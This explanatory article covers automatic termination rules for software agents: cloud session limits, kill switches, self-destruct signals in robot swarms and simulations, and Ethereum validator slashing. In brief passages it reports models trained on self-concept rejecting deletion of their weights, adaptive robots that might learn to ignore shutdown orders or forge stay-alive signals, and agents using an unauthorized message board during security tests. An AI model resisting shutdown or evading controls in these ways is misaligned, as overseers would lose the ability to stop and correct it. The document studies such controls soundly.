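# Irreversible termination rules for autonomous agents in multi-agent systems

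## What an automatic termination rule consists of

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions over time with little or no step-by-step human instruction. People who run many agents at once need a way to remove the ones that misbehave, fail or cost too much. Some use a termination rule, which ends an agent's operation when a stated condition holds, without a person deciding the individual case. The condition is usually that a number crosses a threshold, and designers have used reputation scores, account balances, ranks and vote counts.

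Idleness alone can trigger termination, as in AgentCore Runtime, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate computing power, memory and files. The service shuts down a session that has been idle for 900 seconds. It also shuts down any microVM that reaches a total age of 28,800 seconds (eight hours), even if it is busy. Both limits are defaults, and customers can set either one anywhere between one minute and eight hours.

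The trigger metric of a termination rule is the quantity that sets it off, and the threshold is the value at which it fires. Here the metric is elapsed time, and the thresholds are fifteen minutes of idleness and eight hours of session age. AWS's software carries out the stop. The fifteen minutes also serve as a grace period, because a new request within them keeps the session alive, but nothing an agent does can extend the eight-hour limit. The rule stops one virtual machine, and the service wipes its memory to remove all session data, so customers have to save anything they want to keep elsewhere beforehand. AWS then replaces the terminated instance with a new one, which can do the same job but holds none of the old session. Eight hours was evidently too short for some work, and a second type of runtime, which InfoQ (2026) described in August, allows sessions of up to fourteen days.

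A termination rule based on a score is easier to dispute than one based on elapsed time, because the score only stands in for the agent's conduct. Agent DOS, a Trust3 AI product, has a kill switch that can fire automatically when an agent's security score drops below a preset threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Other designs use reputation, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. According to the paper, an agent can easily inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A rule based on reputation could therefore penalize agents for taking on hard tasks.

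A low score does not have to lead directly to termination. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes graduated authority, under which low-trust agents face spending caps and mandatory oversight. Microsoft (2026) released a toolkit with a trust score from 0 to 1000 in one software package and an emergency kill switch in another. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, sets a minimum reputation for access to work and a lower threshold for exclusion.

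### What can end

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a language-model agent as a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model is a set of weights, the numbers learned in training, and many running agents can share one set. Each running copy is an instance, with its own context and memory.

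The parts of an automatic termination rule can be far apart, as in OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

| Part | Where it is in a typical OpenClaw setup | If only this part ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | A program on the owner's machine | The owner can start it again with everything in place |
| Credentials | A state directory, apart from the memory files | The agent keeps its memory but cannot reach its model or chat accounts |
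| Public identity | An account on a chat platform | Other people can no longer reach the agent under that name |
| Memory | Text files in a separate workspace folder | The agent keeps its accounts but starts without its history |
| Weights | An outside model provider | Every agent on that model loses it; the owner's files remain |

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files in the agent's folder, including one for its persona and tone, one for its name, one for its long-term memory, and a dated log for each day. An owner can kill the process, copy the folder to a new machine, and resume the agent there by pointing the configuration at the folder, but keeping past conversations requires copying a separate database too. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* recommends a private backup of the folder so that the owner can "restore the assistant's 'mind' later". If the owner deletes only the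 folder, the setup command writes fresh template files, and a blank assistant starts using the old accounts. Neither copying nor deleting the folder changes the model weights at the provider.

The weights can also change while the rest continues. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but keeps its identity entirely outside the model, in a specification document and a store of past sessions that software feeds in at every call. Its designers call this arrangement model-agnostic. Researchers have begun to consider several possible answers to whether Ada would still be Ada on another company's model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies models trained to identify with different things, including the weights and the running instance. Models trained to see themselves as weights plus tools, access and memory rejected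 deletion of the weights in 19 to 70% of responses. In four of five models, this rate was lower than for versions trained to identify with the weights alone. These results are evidence about trained responses and don't establish which part is the agent, so a termination rule has to specify what it terminates.

An agent's credentials are separate from its identity, though the two are easy to confuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions, so that the permissions can lapse while the record stays. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya, Dissanayaka et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes revocation, which cuts off an active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the identity and everything attached to it. An agent that has only lost its session may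 still have its registration and the trust of other systems, a situation the paper describes as a dormant threat.

Some of an agent's effects continue even after all five parts of the rule have worked. The agent may have delegated work to another agent or scheduled a task for next week. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent could also set off new activity, for example if another program is set to act when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, and recommends disabling that program first. Revoking authority at the source helps with delegated work because, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. South and colleagues consider revocation largely unsolved in practice, because some tokens work without contacting the issuer, so a revocation does not reach them immediately.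 They suggest credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage if the revocation arrives late.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Suspension stops an agent but leaves its state and identity intact, with a defined way to resume it. State means whatever the agent needs to continue as the same agent: memory, instructions, credentials, history and, where it has its own, weights. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a manual page for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), gives a clear example. Restarting the sandbox interrupts the agent, but its memory files are stored on a volume that persists.

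Termination is a stop that the rules provide no ordinary way to reverse. For example, when a company de-provisions an agent, it deletes the agent's identity from its central directory, which cancels the agent's credentials, and tells every connected system to remove the identifier from its access lists.

A termination is irreversible by rule if someone could technically restart the agent but the rules forbid it. The kill switch sold by the security company CrowdStrike comes close. TechRadar reports that after an authorized administrator triggers it, a policy keeps the agent from relaunching on the chosen machines. The agent's files may be intact, and whoever controls the policy could presumably lift it. Because a person triggers the kill switch, it is not a termination rule in the sense above.

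A termination is irreversible by destruction if the data needed for a restart no longer exist or nobody can read them. The "destroy" command in NVIDIA's manual deletes the sandbox and its storage volume, which permanently removes the memory files unless the owner has backed them up. An owner with a backup from the previous night loses only the data added since then. Deleting one copy is therefore not enough to establish destruction, because every copy must be gone or unreadable.

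Destruction also removes evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify their own memory and skills, recommends quarantining suspect data and recording where it came from and what it influenced before deleting it. An archive, meaning a stored copy of state or records, can help an investigation even if nobody revives the agent.

### Why leave the decision to a rule

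The usual reason for making termination automatic is speed. In ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point argues that the stop must be immediate and automatic when an attacker has hijacked an agent, because a person cannot react at machine speed. NVIDIA claims that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Both companies have products to sell, but the need for speed is hard to dispute. However, it gives no reason to make the stop permanent, because a quarantined agent can wait while somebody reads the logs.

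The number of agents is a better reason, because it also affects the review. South and colleagues estimate that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people who face that many requests start approving them by reflex. Homeland Security Newswire, citing an outside investigation, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board during security tests. A human supervisor could not read that many in real time.

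When agents have no common owner, it may be unclear who has the authority to terminate them. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises this question even for ordinary business software, where the vendor and the customer's head of IT might both claim control of the switch. The question is harder in open markets. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that an agent's market identity need not have a lasting tie to any accountable person or organization. Participants who cannot agree on a judge may still agree on a formula, and if the formula allows no appeal, they don't have to appoint a judge later. Leaving deterrence aside, this is probably the strongest practical reason to make termination final.

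The drawback is that nothing outside the metric can affect the decision. A human decision-maker might learn that a sensor had failed or that another agent had caused the damage. Under an automatic rule, such facts can be considered only afterwards, through an appeal or a restoration, and a final rule allows neither. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists wrongful activation among the failures that a law on stopping must address, and finds that none of forty AI governance instruments fully sets out what to preserve or when operation may resume. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts on agent systems and found a clear way to contest a decision in one of them and clear recovery or rollback in two. It cautions that the systems may have controls that the artifacts omit.

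### How many terminations are mistakes

A false positive is the termination or suspension of an agent that did nothing to warrant it. Even a good metric can produce many of them. In a hypothetical system of 10,000 agents, 1% are harmful, and the metric flags 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

| | Harmful | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 |
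| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The rule terminates 293 agents, and 198 of them, about two thirds, are sound agents terminated by mistake. This happens because harmful agents are so rare that 2% of the sound agents outnumber 95% of the harmful ones. If p is the share of agents that are harmful, s the share of harmful agents that the metric flags, and f the share of sound agents that it wrongly flags, the mistaken share of all terminations is (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps]. If 10% of agents were harmful instead of 1%, about one termination in six would be mistaken. At 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall below roughly 0.96% for most terminations to be correct. These figures are for a single check, and a rule that repeats the check can keep adding errors.

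Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes the same complaint about kill switches in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that the hard part is working out in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

Suppose that each flag leads to a suspension and a review instead. The metric is no more accurate and still stops 198 sound agents, but reviewers have 293 cases to read instead of 10,000 agents to watch. At twenty minutes a case, that takes about 98 hours. If the reviewers misjudge one in twenty of both the sound and the harmful agents, about 10 sound agents are terminated permanently instead of 198, and about 5 harmful ones return to work, in addition to the 5 that the metric missed. The choice depends on how much damage a released agent can do. Review looks like an easy choice for most agents, but it might not be for one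 that could cause a catastrophe in an hour.

Check Point warns that suspending an agent can leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half-finished, and that users will work around controls that interrupt too readily. The company prefers to block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In its own experiments, which took place in a research setting and did not test a commercial product, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism.

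### Five questions for any termination rule

Perez asks four questions about a stop: what can be interrupted, who may stop what, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. For a rule that acts without a human decision, what happens after the stop is an equally important fifth question.

1. **What does the system measure?** The answer includes how far the number can drift from the conduct it stands for, and who can manipulate it.
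2. **Who can override the rule?** An AWS customer can change the time limits in advance. That is a different power from halting a termination under way or reversing one afterwards.
3. **What ends?** It may be a process, credentials, a public identity, memory or weights, and a rule that ends one can leave the others running.
4. **What remains?** Someone may hold a backup or an archive, and the answer decides whether a "permanent" stop is irreversible by rule or by destruction.
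5. **Can the agent return?** A formal route back is only half of this. *Tempting the Agent* points to the old problem of cheap pseudonyms, in which a participant sheds a bad record by taking a new name, and observes that software can automate the creation of new identities. Such re-entry lets an owner back in under a rule that bars the agent forever, while a sound agent whose value lay in its history has no comparable remedy.

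## Self-destruct signals in robot teams and self-managing computers

A program that copies itself in a loop has no natural end, and the biologist Tom Ray argued in *Artificial Death* that any system meant to evolve needs some form of death. Engineers had a more practical reason to build an ending into mobile agents, which travel from one computer to another to do their work, because an agent can arrive after its task has stopped making sense. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2004), Sterritt and Hinchey retell a story about a retired server whose operators gave its name to a new computer a few years later. The new computer received mail, much of it three years old, that internet relays had held until a machine of that name came back. A mobile agent could turn up just as late, working properly and carrying valid credentials, and install an ancient upgrade that brings down the network.

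Roy Sterritt of the University of Ulster and Mike Hinchey of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center took their remedy from apoptosis, the controlled process by which a cell dismantles itself. In the account they rely on, a cell destroys itself by default and survives only as long as it keeps receiving chemical "stay alive" signals. This protects the body from cells that have strayed into the wrong tissue or cannot stop dividing, and that might otherwise form a tumour.

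The main example was the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a NASA concept for a mission between 2020 and 2030. A factory ship would release 1,000 tiny spacecraft to explore the asteroid belt, and as many as 60 to 70% of them would be lost on entering it. The survivors would form groups in which a ruler craft directs workers, each carrying its own instrument. Because an answer from Earth could take more than 40 minutes, the ruler would have to manage its group without waiting for a person.

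### Death by default

Sterritt and Hinchey's design builds on two signals that engineers already used. With "I am alive" a component reports that it is still running, and with "I am healthy" it adds how well. The new "stay alive" signal goes from the manager to the agent, and death by default works as follows:

1. The agent starts a countdown to its own destruction.
2. The ruler checks whether the agent is working in the right context and behaving acceptably.
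3. If so, the ruler sends a stay-alive signal, and the agent restarts the countdown.
4. If not, the ruler sends nothing, and the agent destroys itself when the countdown ends.

The idle limit in AWS's AgentCore Runtime is a mild relative of this rule, since a session there continues only while requests keep arriving.

In ANTS, a ruler would withhold the signal from a worker that disrupts the others and fails to repair itself, or from one that a collision or solar storm has damaged. It would also withhold the signal from a craft whose batteries no longer recharge sufficiently, which the designers expected to happen after several months. According to the magazine Tech Briefs, the signal depends on the system's functioning status and operating state. This trigger metric is vague, and Sterritt and Hinchey give no threshold for it.

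They give no experiment either. In 2004 they wrote that, without an agreed standard for agent security, the general proposal could only be "put out there" as a concept. For ANTS, they assumed a private environment where the craft can trust mission control. *Apoptotic Computing*, a later book chapter, still describes programmed death by default as a long-term goal.

### When the signal does not arrive

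Under death by command, an agent runs until it receives an order to destroy itself. Sterritt, in *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), distrusts this method because the order will never reach an agent that carries password updates and has ended up in a hostile environment, and because an adaptive robot may learn to ignore the order. Death by default could have the second problem too, since an adaptive robot might learn to stop its own countdown or forge the signal. Sterritt addresses this by placing the control outside the agent's "self", so that the agent stops unless its environment supplies the right credentials. This helps only if the agent can neither reach the countdown nor produce the credentials.

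In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems* (2009), Sterritt and Hinchey added a milder alternative to self-destruction. They call it quiescence, or self-sleep, after cells that have stopped dividing but may start again. An agent carrying an outdated upgrade would fall asleep just before the risky step and wait until its behaviour has been confirmed. ANTS workers could sleep through a solar storm. A sleeping agent may later resume its work or go on to self-destruct.

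Sleep, like destruction, can follow either from an order or from the absence of a signal. The difference matters most when an agent loses contact:

| Rule | A sound agent loses contact | A faulty agent loses contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death by default | It destroys itself by mistake | It destroys itself |
| Death by command | It keeps working | It keeps running, out of reach |
| Sleep by default | It stops until contact returns | It stops, and its manager can examine it later |
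| Sleep by command | It keeps working | It keeps running, out of reach |

Death by default destroys fewer sound agents when the countdown tolerates more missed signals. Suppose that 1,000 craft each receive a signal every minute, that 1% of signals are lost independently of one another, and that a craft destroys itself after three misses in a row. The chance of three misses in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Each craft receives 1,440 signals a day, so the swarm would lose about 1.4 sound craft a day. Raising the limit to five misses would reduce the loss to about one craft in 19 years, but a faulty craft would have two more minutes before it destroyed itself.

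This calculation is weak because it assumes that losses are independent. A solar storm or a jammer could block every signal for an hour, and then the whole swarm would destroy itself. If a single ruler fails, its whole group could also destroy itself unless another craft takes over the signalling before the countdowns run out.

Sleep by default avoids most of this damage. A craft that sleeps when the signals stop is almost as harmless as a destroyed one, and it can wake when contact returns. The remaining reason to destroy an agent is that its contents would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A hostile host could read the passwords in a sleeping agent, and destroying the agent prevents this unless the host has already copied them. Even then, destroying only the credentials and keeping the agent's memory may be enough.

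### Telling a faulty neighbour to stop

ANTS relies on a ruler that can tell which agents are faulty. In *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, Olsen and Siegelmann (2007) left this judgement to the agents' neighbours. In one of their motivating examples, a faulty robot attacks its teammates, and they convince it to power itself off. Olsen and Siegelmann assume that outsiders can repair the robot or that the team can reach its goal without it. If somebody repairs the robot and switches it back on, the shutdown was only a suspension.

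Olsen and Siegelmann ran their tests in a simulation, not on robots. In the simulation, called HADES (Healing and Agent Death Encouraging Stability), agents live on a grid of 40 × 40 × 20 cells. Healthy agents keep the space around them empty, so their number levels off at 4,000 although the grid has 32,000 cells. Each agent has four routines: one copies the agent, one suppresses copying when it senses damage, one repairs damage, and one shuts the agent down if repair keeps failing. At each step, a healthy agent dies with probability 0.0024, which represents causes such as age, and copies itself with probability 0.0025 if it has room. This copying is the only form of regeneration, as a new copy of a neighbour fills the gap that a dead agent leaves.

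An agent becomes irregular when damage hits its repair, death, suppression and copying routines, in that order. It then copies itself whether or not there is room, passes the damage on to its copies and pushes healthy agents aside.

Two messages are meant to stop this. When another agent invades a healthy agent's space, the healthy agent sends "Please Die", which reaches only nearby agents. Every agent counts the messages it receives and shuts down when the count reaches a set limit. It then sends "I Died" at twice the strength of "Please Die", and this message also counts towards its neighbours' limits. Because irregular agents sit packed together while healthy ones keep their distance, a death inside a cluster tends to trigger more deaths there but spare most healthy agents.

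Olsen and Siegelmann ran each version for 1,000 steps. These are some of the final counts:

| Version | Healthy agents | Irregular agents | Irregular share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 2, both messages counted together | 2,996 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Limit of 2 for each message | 2,588 | 105 | 3.9% |
| Limit of 3 for each message | 2,187 | 170 | 7.2% |
| Limit of 10 for each message | 18 | 720 | 97.6% |
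| Limit of 2, signalling starts at 1,000 irregular agents | 2,021 | 224 | 10.0% |
| Limit of 2, signalling starts at 10,000 irregular agents | 15 | 656 | 97.8% |

The second message was essential. With "Please Die" alone, the irregular agents grew to about 30,000 and the healthy ones fell below 400, and lowering the limit to 1 did not help. Among the versions with both messages, those with a low limit and an early start worked best. The paper gives one figure per version and does not report how much results varied between runs, so the small differences near the top of the table may not mean much. The collapse in two of the versions is too large to dismiss for that reason.

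Even the best version left a quarter fewer healthy agents than the original 4,000. Copying exceeds natural death by only 0.0001 per agent per step, so the population would need roughly 3,000 more steps to recover, even if every agent always had room to copy itself. In a forerunner of the study, Olsen and Siegelmann's *Artificial Death for Attaining System Longevity*, a population of about 2,250 also shrank, to about 1,000 after some 25,000 steps, probably because copying could not keep up with natural death and self-destruction together. A termination rule can therefore gradually shrink a population even if it never picks the wrong agent.

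### False death messages

Olsen and Siegelmann point out that irregular agents can also send death messages to healthy ones. Their defence has two parts. An agent shuts down only after receiving several death messages, and an irregular agent sends just one message in its life, "I Died", when it dies, so it cannot flood its neighbours.

The one-message limit is an assumption of the simulation. In a real network, a hostile agent could send "Please Die" repeatedly, or announce its death and keep running. The protocol also needs irregular agents to count messages and obey them, even though their shutdown routine is among those damaged. Olsen and Siegelmann call this remaining obedience "citizenship" and say the method is for systems whose agents share the goal of keeping the system running. In their abstract, they claim robustness to attacks as well as failures, but HADES contains no agent that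 lies or disobeys.

Requiring several messages is a real defence, but it weakens as faulty agents become more common. Suppose that a healthy agent has n neighbours, that each is faulty with probability f, and that every faulty neighbour sends one false message. If the agent shuts down after k messages, the probability that false messages alone kill it is

P = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

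where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neighbours. With six neighbours and a limit of 2, P is about 0.15% if 1% of agents are faulty, 11% if 10% are, and 58% if 30% are. Raising the limit to 4 would cut the last figure to 7%. However, a higher limit also shields faulty agents from justified messages, and in HADES a limit of 10 let them take over. Faulty agents that cluster, as they do in HADES, are a greater danger to the healthy agents next to them than these figures suggest.

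The runs with delayed signalling come closest to testing the defence against large numbers of irregular agents. When signalling began at 1,000 irregular agents, healthy agents kept a clear majority. When it began at 10,000, the messages still killed most of the irregular agents, but only 15 healthy agents were left at the end. Irregular agents had been crowding out healthy ones before signalling began, so the result does not show how many healthy agents died from false messages. It does show that the protocol could not rescue a system that already had many irregular agents.

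Counting only messages from different senders would not help much if a faulty agent can copy itself freely, because each copy is a new sender. Olsen and Siegelmann suggest, as future work, that agents could trust some senders more than others. This would be a simple reputation system, and hostile agents can attack reputation systems too, for example by lowering a rival's score.

### Why death is cheap here, and when it is not

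Both designs can tolerate some mistakes because they treat agents as replaceable. Every healthy HADES agent runs the same routines and holds nothing unique, so if one dies by mistake, the system is short one agent until a neighbour makes a copy. *Mortal Machines* (2025) examines what mortality means for processes that someone can copy, pause, reset or deliberately erase. Mortality probably means very little for an agent whose neighbour is identical to it.

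ANTS fits this description less well. In Sterritt and Hinchey's *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* (2005), another worker reconfigures itself to take on a lost worker's role, and a worker can also replace a lost ruler. But each worker carries a unique instrument that reconfiguration cannot reproduce, which may be why the plan also allows for new craft from Earth. The plan does not include a step in which a worker hands over its unsent observations before it destroys itself.

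Termination loses much more when the agent has unique memory, such as an assistant that has kept two years of notes on a client. A replacement built from a standard template can do the same kinds of task but lacks the client's history. Restoring the notes from a backup works if the fault lay elsewhere, but if the notes caused the fault, the backup may bring it back, much as an irregular HADES agent passes its damage to its copies. The owner then has to choose between a clean replacement without the history and one with the history that may be faulty, unless somebody can inspect the old memory and separate the good parts from the bad. Suspending or archiving the agent keeps its memory available for that inspection.

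Even a correct termination can leave obligations unmet, because a faulty agent's customers still expect their orders. Olsen and Siegelmann describe an existing "citizen" approach, in which an external system learns of an agent's death and reassigns its tasks. This works when the external system knows about a task and another agent can do it. It fails if the only record of a promise was in the dead agent's memory, or if the other party has not agreed to a substitute. If an agent held the only key to an account, its successor cannot use the money there to pay the agent's debts.

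## Ethereum: validators removed for good by the protocol

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together and extend one block of entries at a time. For years it has applied automatic termination rules to software with real money at stake. By contrast, Sterritt and Hinchey's swarm was a concept, and Olsen and Siegelmann's agents ran in a simulation.

A validator is a program that votes on which blocks belong in the ledger and occasionally proposes one. It acts for an owner who has locked up at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. According to Ethereum's guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, the owner earns ether when the validator votes correctly and on time, and loses ether when it misses votes. Each validator signs its messages with a secret key, and other computers on the network identify it only by the matching public key. A validator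 follows fixed rules and makes far fewer choices than a language-model agent, but it can run for months without instructions.

The protocol automatically removes validators under two rules. Slashing removes a validator that has signed two contradictory messages. Ejection removes one whose effective balance, roughly its stake rounded down to whole ether, has fallen to 16 ETH. The current rules come from Ethereum's *Electra*, the part of the specification that took effect with the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. Ethereum's *Fulu*, which followed in December 2025, left both rules unchanged. As of late November 2026, the next upgrade had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

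### How slashing works

A vote links two checkpoints in the ledger, an earlier source and a later target. Ethereum numbers them by epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes. A validator commits a slashable offence if it signs any of these pairs:

- two different blocks for the same slot, the twelve seconds allotted to one block
- two different votes with the same target epoch
- two votes of which one surrounds the other, such as a vote from epoch 10 to epoch 15 and a vote from epoch 11 to epoch 14

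The copy of the specification that Prysmatic Labs, a maker of validator software, keeps with its code tests for both voting offences by comparing the contents of the two votes. Motives and network conditions play no part. After that, slashing proceeds as follows:

1. Another validator includes the two signed messages in a block that it proposes, and every computer on the network can check them.
2. The protocol deducts 1/4096 of the offender's effective balance, which is 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. It pays the same amount to the validator that included the proof.
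3. The offender enters the queue for a forced exit.
4. Its stake stays locked for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. During this time the protocol penalizes it as if it were missing every vote, which costs about 0.05 ETH according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*.
5. Halfway through the wait, the protocol deducts a correlation penalty, which grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time.
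6. After the wait, the protocol pays the remaining stake to the owner.

Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* puts the initial penalty at 0.25 ETH in the first version of the rules, then 0.5 and 1 ETH, until Pectra cut it to 0.0078 ETH. Pectra also raised the maximum effective balance of a single validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32 of their balance, which *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* examined before the change, the largest validators would have lost 64 ETH at once for one mistake, instead of the 0.5 ETH they lose now. Benjamin Edgington, in eth2book's *Slashing*, had argued for abolishing the initial penalty because in practice it only punished small owners who had set up their validators wrongly.

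The correlation penalty does most of the work against a coordinated attack. If B is the validator's effective balance, S the total stake slashed between 18 days before and 18 days after its own slashing, and T the total active stake, then

correlation penalty = B × min(3S/T, 1).

| Share of all stake slashed in the window (S/T) | Correlation penalty for 32 ETH |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.096 ETH |
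| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

One third is also the smallest share of stake that must vote for two conflicting blocks for both to become final, because each block needs votes from validators with two thirds of the stake. If validators with at least a third of the stake do vote for both, they lose their entire stake to the penalty. A validator slashed alone loses almost nothing at this stage, and its total loss is about 0.06 ETH, or 0.2% of its stake.

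### Ejection for a low balance

An offline validator loses money at about the same daily rate as a slashed one that is waiting to leave. Based on Figment's figure, a validator with 32 ETH would have to be offline for more than 30 years before its balance fell low enough to trigger ejection. The owner can stop the decline at any time by depositing more ether.

The threshold matters mainly in an emergency. If more than a third of the stake is offline, the remaining validators cannot reach the two-thirds majority that makes blocks final. After four epochs without a final block, a rule called the inactivity leak drains the stake of absent validators much faster, until the active ones hold two thirds again. The leak applies regardless of why a validator is absent. If a cable failure cut off a whole region, honest validators there would lose stake at the same rate as those that had left deliberately,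 and a long enough failure would eject them.

The protocol limits how quickly it can remove validators. Validators that are slashed, ejected or leaving voluntarily all go through the same queue, which lets out at most 256 ETH of stake per epoch, or eight validators with 32 ETH each. ANTS had no such limit, so one solar storm could have destroyed the whole swarm.

### What ends and what the owner keeps

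Removal retires the validator's key but does not affect the program or the machine, and the same program can keep running other validators under other keys. Under the specification, once a key has exited and its stake has become withdrawable, any new deposit to it "will never become active". This applies to every exit, including a voluntary one. The protocol's rules make removal irreversible, even though the owner still has the key and everything else needed to run the validator.

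The owner can start again under a new key by adding about 0.06 ETH to the recovered stake to bring it back to 32 ETH. Such re-entry would defeat a rule that excludes agents for a bad reputation, but it does little harm here because Ethereum relies on deposits instead, and every new key needs a full deposit that the protocol can take away.

Nobody can stop or reverse an individual slashing. The only way around the rule is to persuade the people who run Ethereum's software to install a different version. Other networks secured by deposits seem nearly as strict. In *Comparing Slashing Penalties on Proof-of-Stake Networks*, Alston (2024) examined the seventy largest and reports that human judgement affects the penalty only in limited cases.

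### Who has been slashed, and why

Rated's *Slashings*, a public tally that runs into 2026, counts 573 slashed validator keys in 151 separate events. The largest event involved 77 keys. People who run their own validators account for 227 of the keys, and operators with more than 5,000 keys account for 243. The exchange Kraken has lost 108, the Swiss company Bitcoin Suisse 99, and the infrastructure company Ankr 50.

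According to Edgington, as far as anyone can determine, every slashing so far except one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines at once. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators. This record is hard to reconcile with Ethereum's own guide, which describes slashable acts as "very difficult to do accidentally".

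The best-documented recent case is from 10 September 2025. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes two incidents on its service, which divides the running of each validator among several operators. One validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC, and a group of 39 at 13:17. SSV's team traced the group to Ankr and contacted the company 21 minutes later. Ankr shut down the affected operators within another seven minutes, but this was too late to save the 39 validators. Ankr found that it had started a parallel copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance.

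The cause of the first incident is less clear. SSV's logs contained only one of the two conflicting votes, so SSV concluded that the other came from elsewhere, though it had an interest in clearing its own software. Unlock Blockchain reports that a migration at another company, Allnodes, had left a duplicate setup running. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the incident to operator error, but it refers readers to SSV's post-mortem for details, so it may not be independent confirmation.

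Press reports probably overstated how much the slashed validators lost. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, and Unlock Blockchain reported the same loss for each validator. Under the current rules, the initial penalties for 39 validators with 32 ETH each total 0.305 ETH, so someone may have mistaken the total for the individual loss. If 35 million ETH was staked across the network, the correlation penalty for 40 slashed validators would have added only about 0.0035 ETH each.

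### When a backup causes the removal

For most agents, a backup is protection against a mistaken termination. For a validator, starting the backup can cause the termination.

This can happen even with a single machine. In an example from the staking company Kiln, a validator votes, and then a poor connection leads its machine to switch to a competing branch of the ledger. The program restarts, has no record of its earlier vote, and votes again for the same slot on the new branch, contradicting its first vote. Validator software prevents this with a local database of everything the validator has signed. After a restart, the program checks the database and does not sign a second vote for that slot, so the validator loses at most the reward for one vote. Offchain Labs' *Slashing* says that the company's software turns this protection on by default.

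A backup can defeat the protection in two ways. An old copy lacks the votes that the validator has signed since the copy was made. Even an up-to-date copy is dangerous while the original is running, because each has its own database, which does not contain the other's votes.

Ethereum's designers accepted this risk on purpose. Edgington cites a design document by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, which says the penalty for proposing two blocks is specifically meant to discourage owners from running a main machine and a backup at the same time. An owner who cannot reach the main machine may not know whether it has stopped or has only lost contact with them. Waiting is usually cheaper than starting the backup and risking slashing. A validator loses about 0.0014 ETH in penalties for each day offline, so it would take roughly six weeks to lose as much as in one isolated slashing, and it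 keeps its place while offline.

To restore an agent safely, the owner therefore needs a good copy of its state and must also make sure that the original can no longer act, for instance by revoking its credentials first. This is difficult on Ethereum because the copy needs the same signing key as the original.

### What two signed messages can prove

Two contradictory signatures are more reliable evidence than reputation scores or neighbours' complaints, which are estimates and sometimes wrong about what an agent did. Anyone can check the signatures against the public key, and a rival cannot forge them without the secret key. The false-positive rate is practically zero, so most terminations are correct even when offenders are rare, unlike in the earlier example of 10,000 agents.

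However, the proof shows only what the key signed, not who signed it or why. A thief with a copy of the key can get an honest owner's validator slashed. Slashing detects contradictory messages almost perfectly, but it has a very poor record of detecting attackers, since nearly everyone it has caught was careless. Attackers may be absent because slashing deters them, but the count of slashed validators can't show whether that is the reason.

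The correlation penalty is a sensible response to this ambiguity, because it treats lone offenders as careless and large groups as dangerous. But if a faulty update made a third of all validators contradict themselves, their owners would lose their entire stake, just as conspirators would. Ethereum's guide says that the penalties should discourage dependence on a single validator program, which is fair advice but doesn't help an owner whose program turns out to be faulty.

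Proofs must also be included in a block before the validator's stake becomes withdrawable, because the validator can't be slashed after that. Someone also has to look for contradictions. The specification allows for a separate reward for whoever finds them, but Edgington explains that a block proposer could steal the report and claim the reward. The network therefore relies on volunteers, though it needs only one diligent volunteer.

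Many kinds of misconduct leave no contradiction at all:

- **Absence.** A missing vote may mean that the validator was idle, that the network lost its message, or that others left the vote out of their blocks. Ethereum fines absence but does not slash for it.
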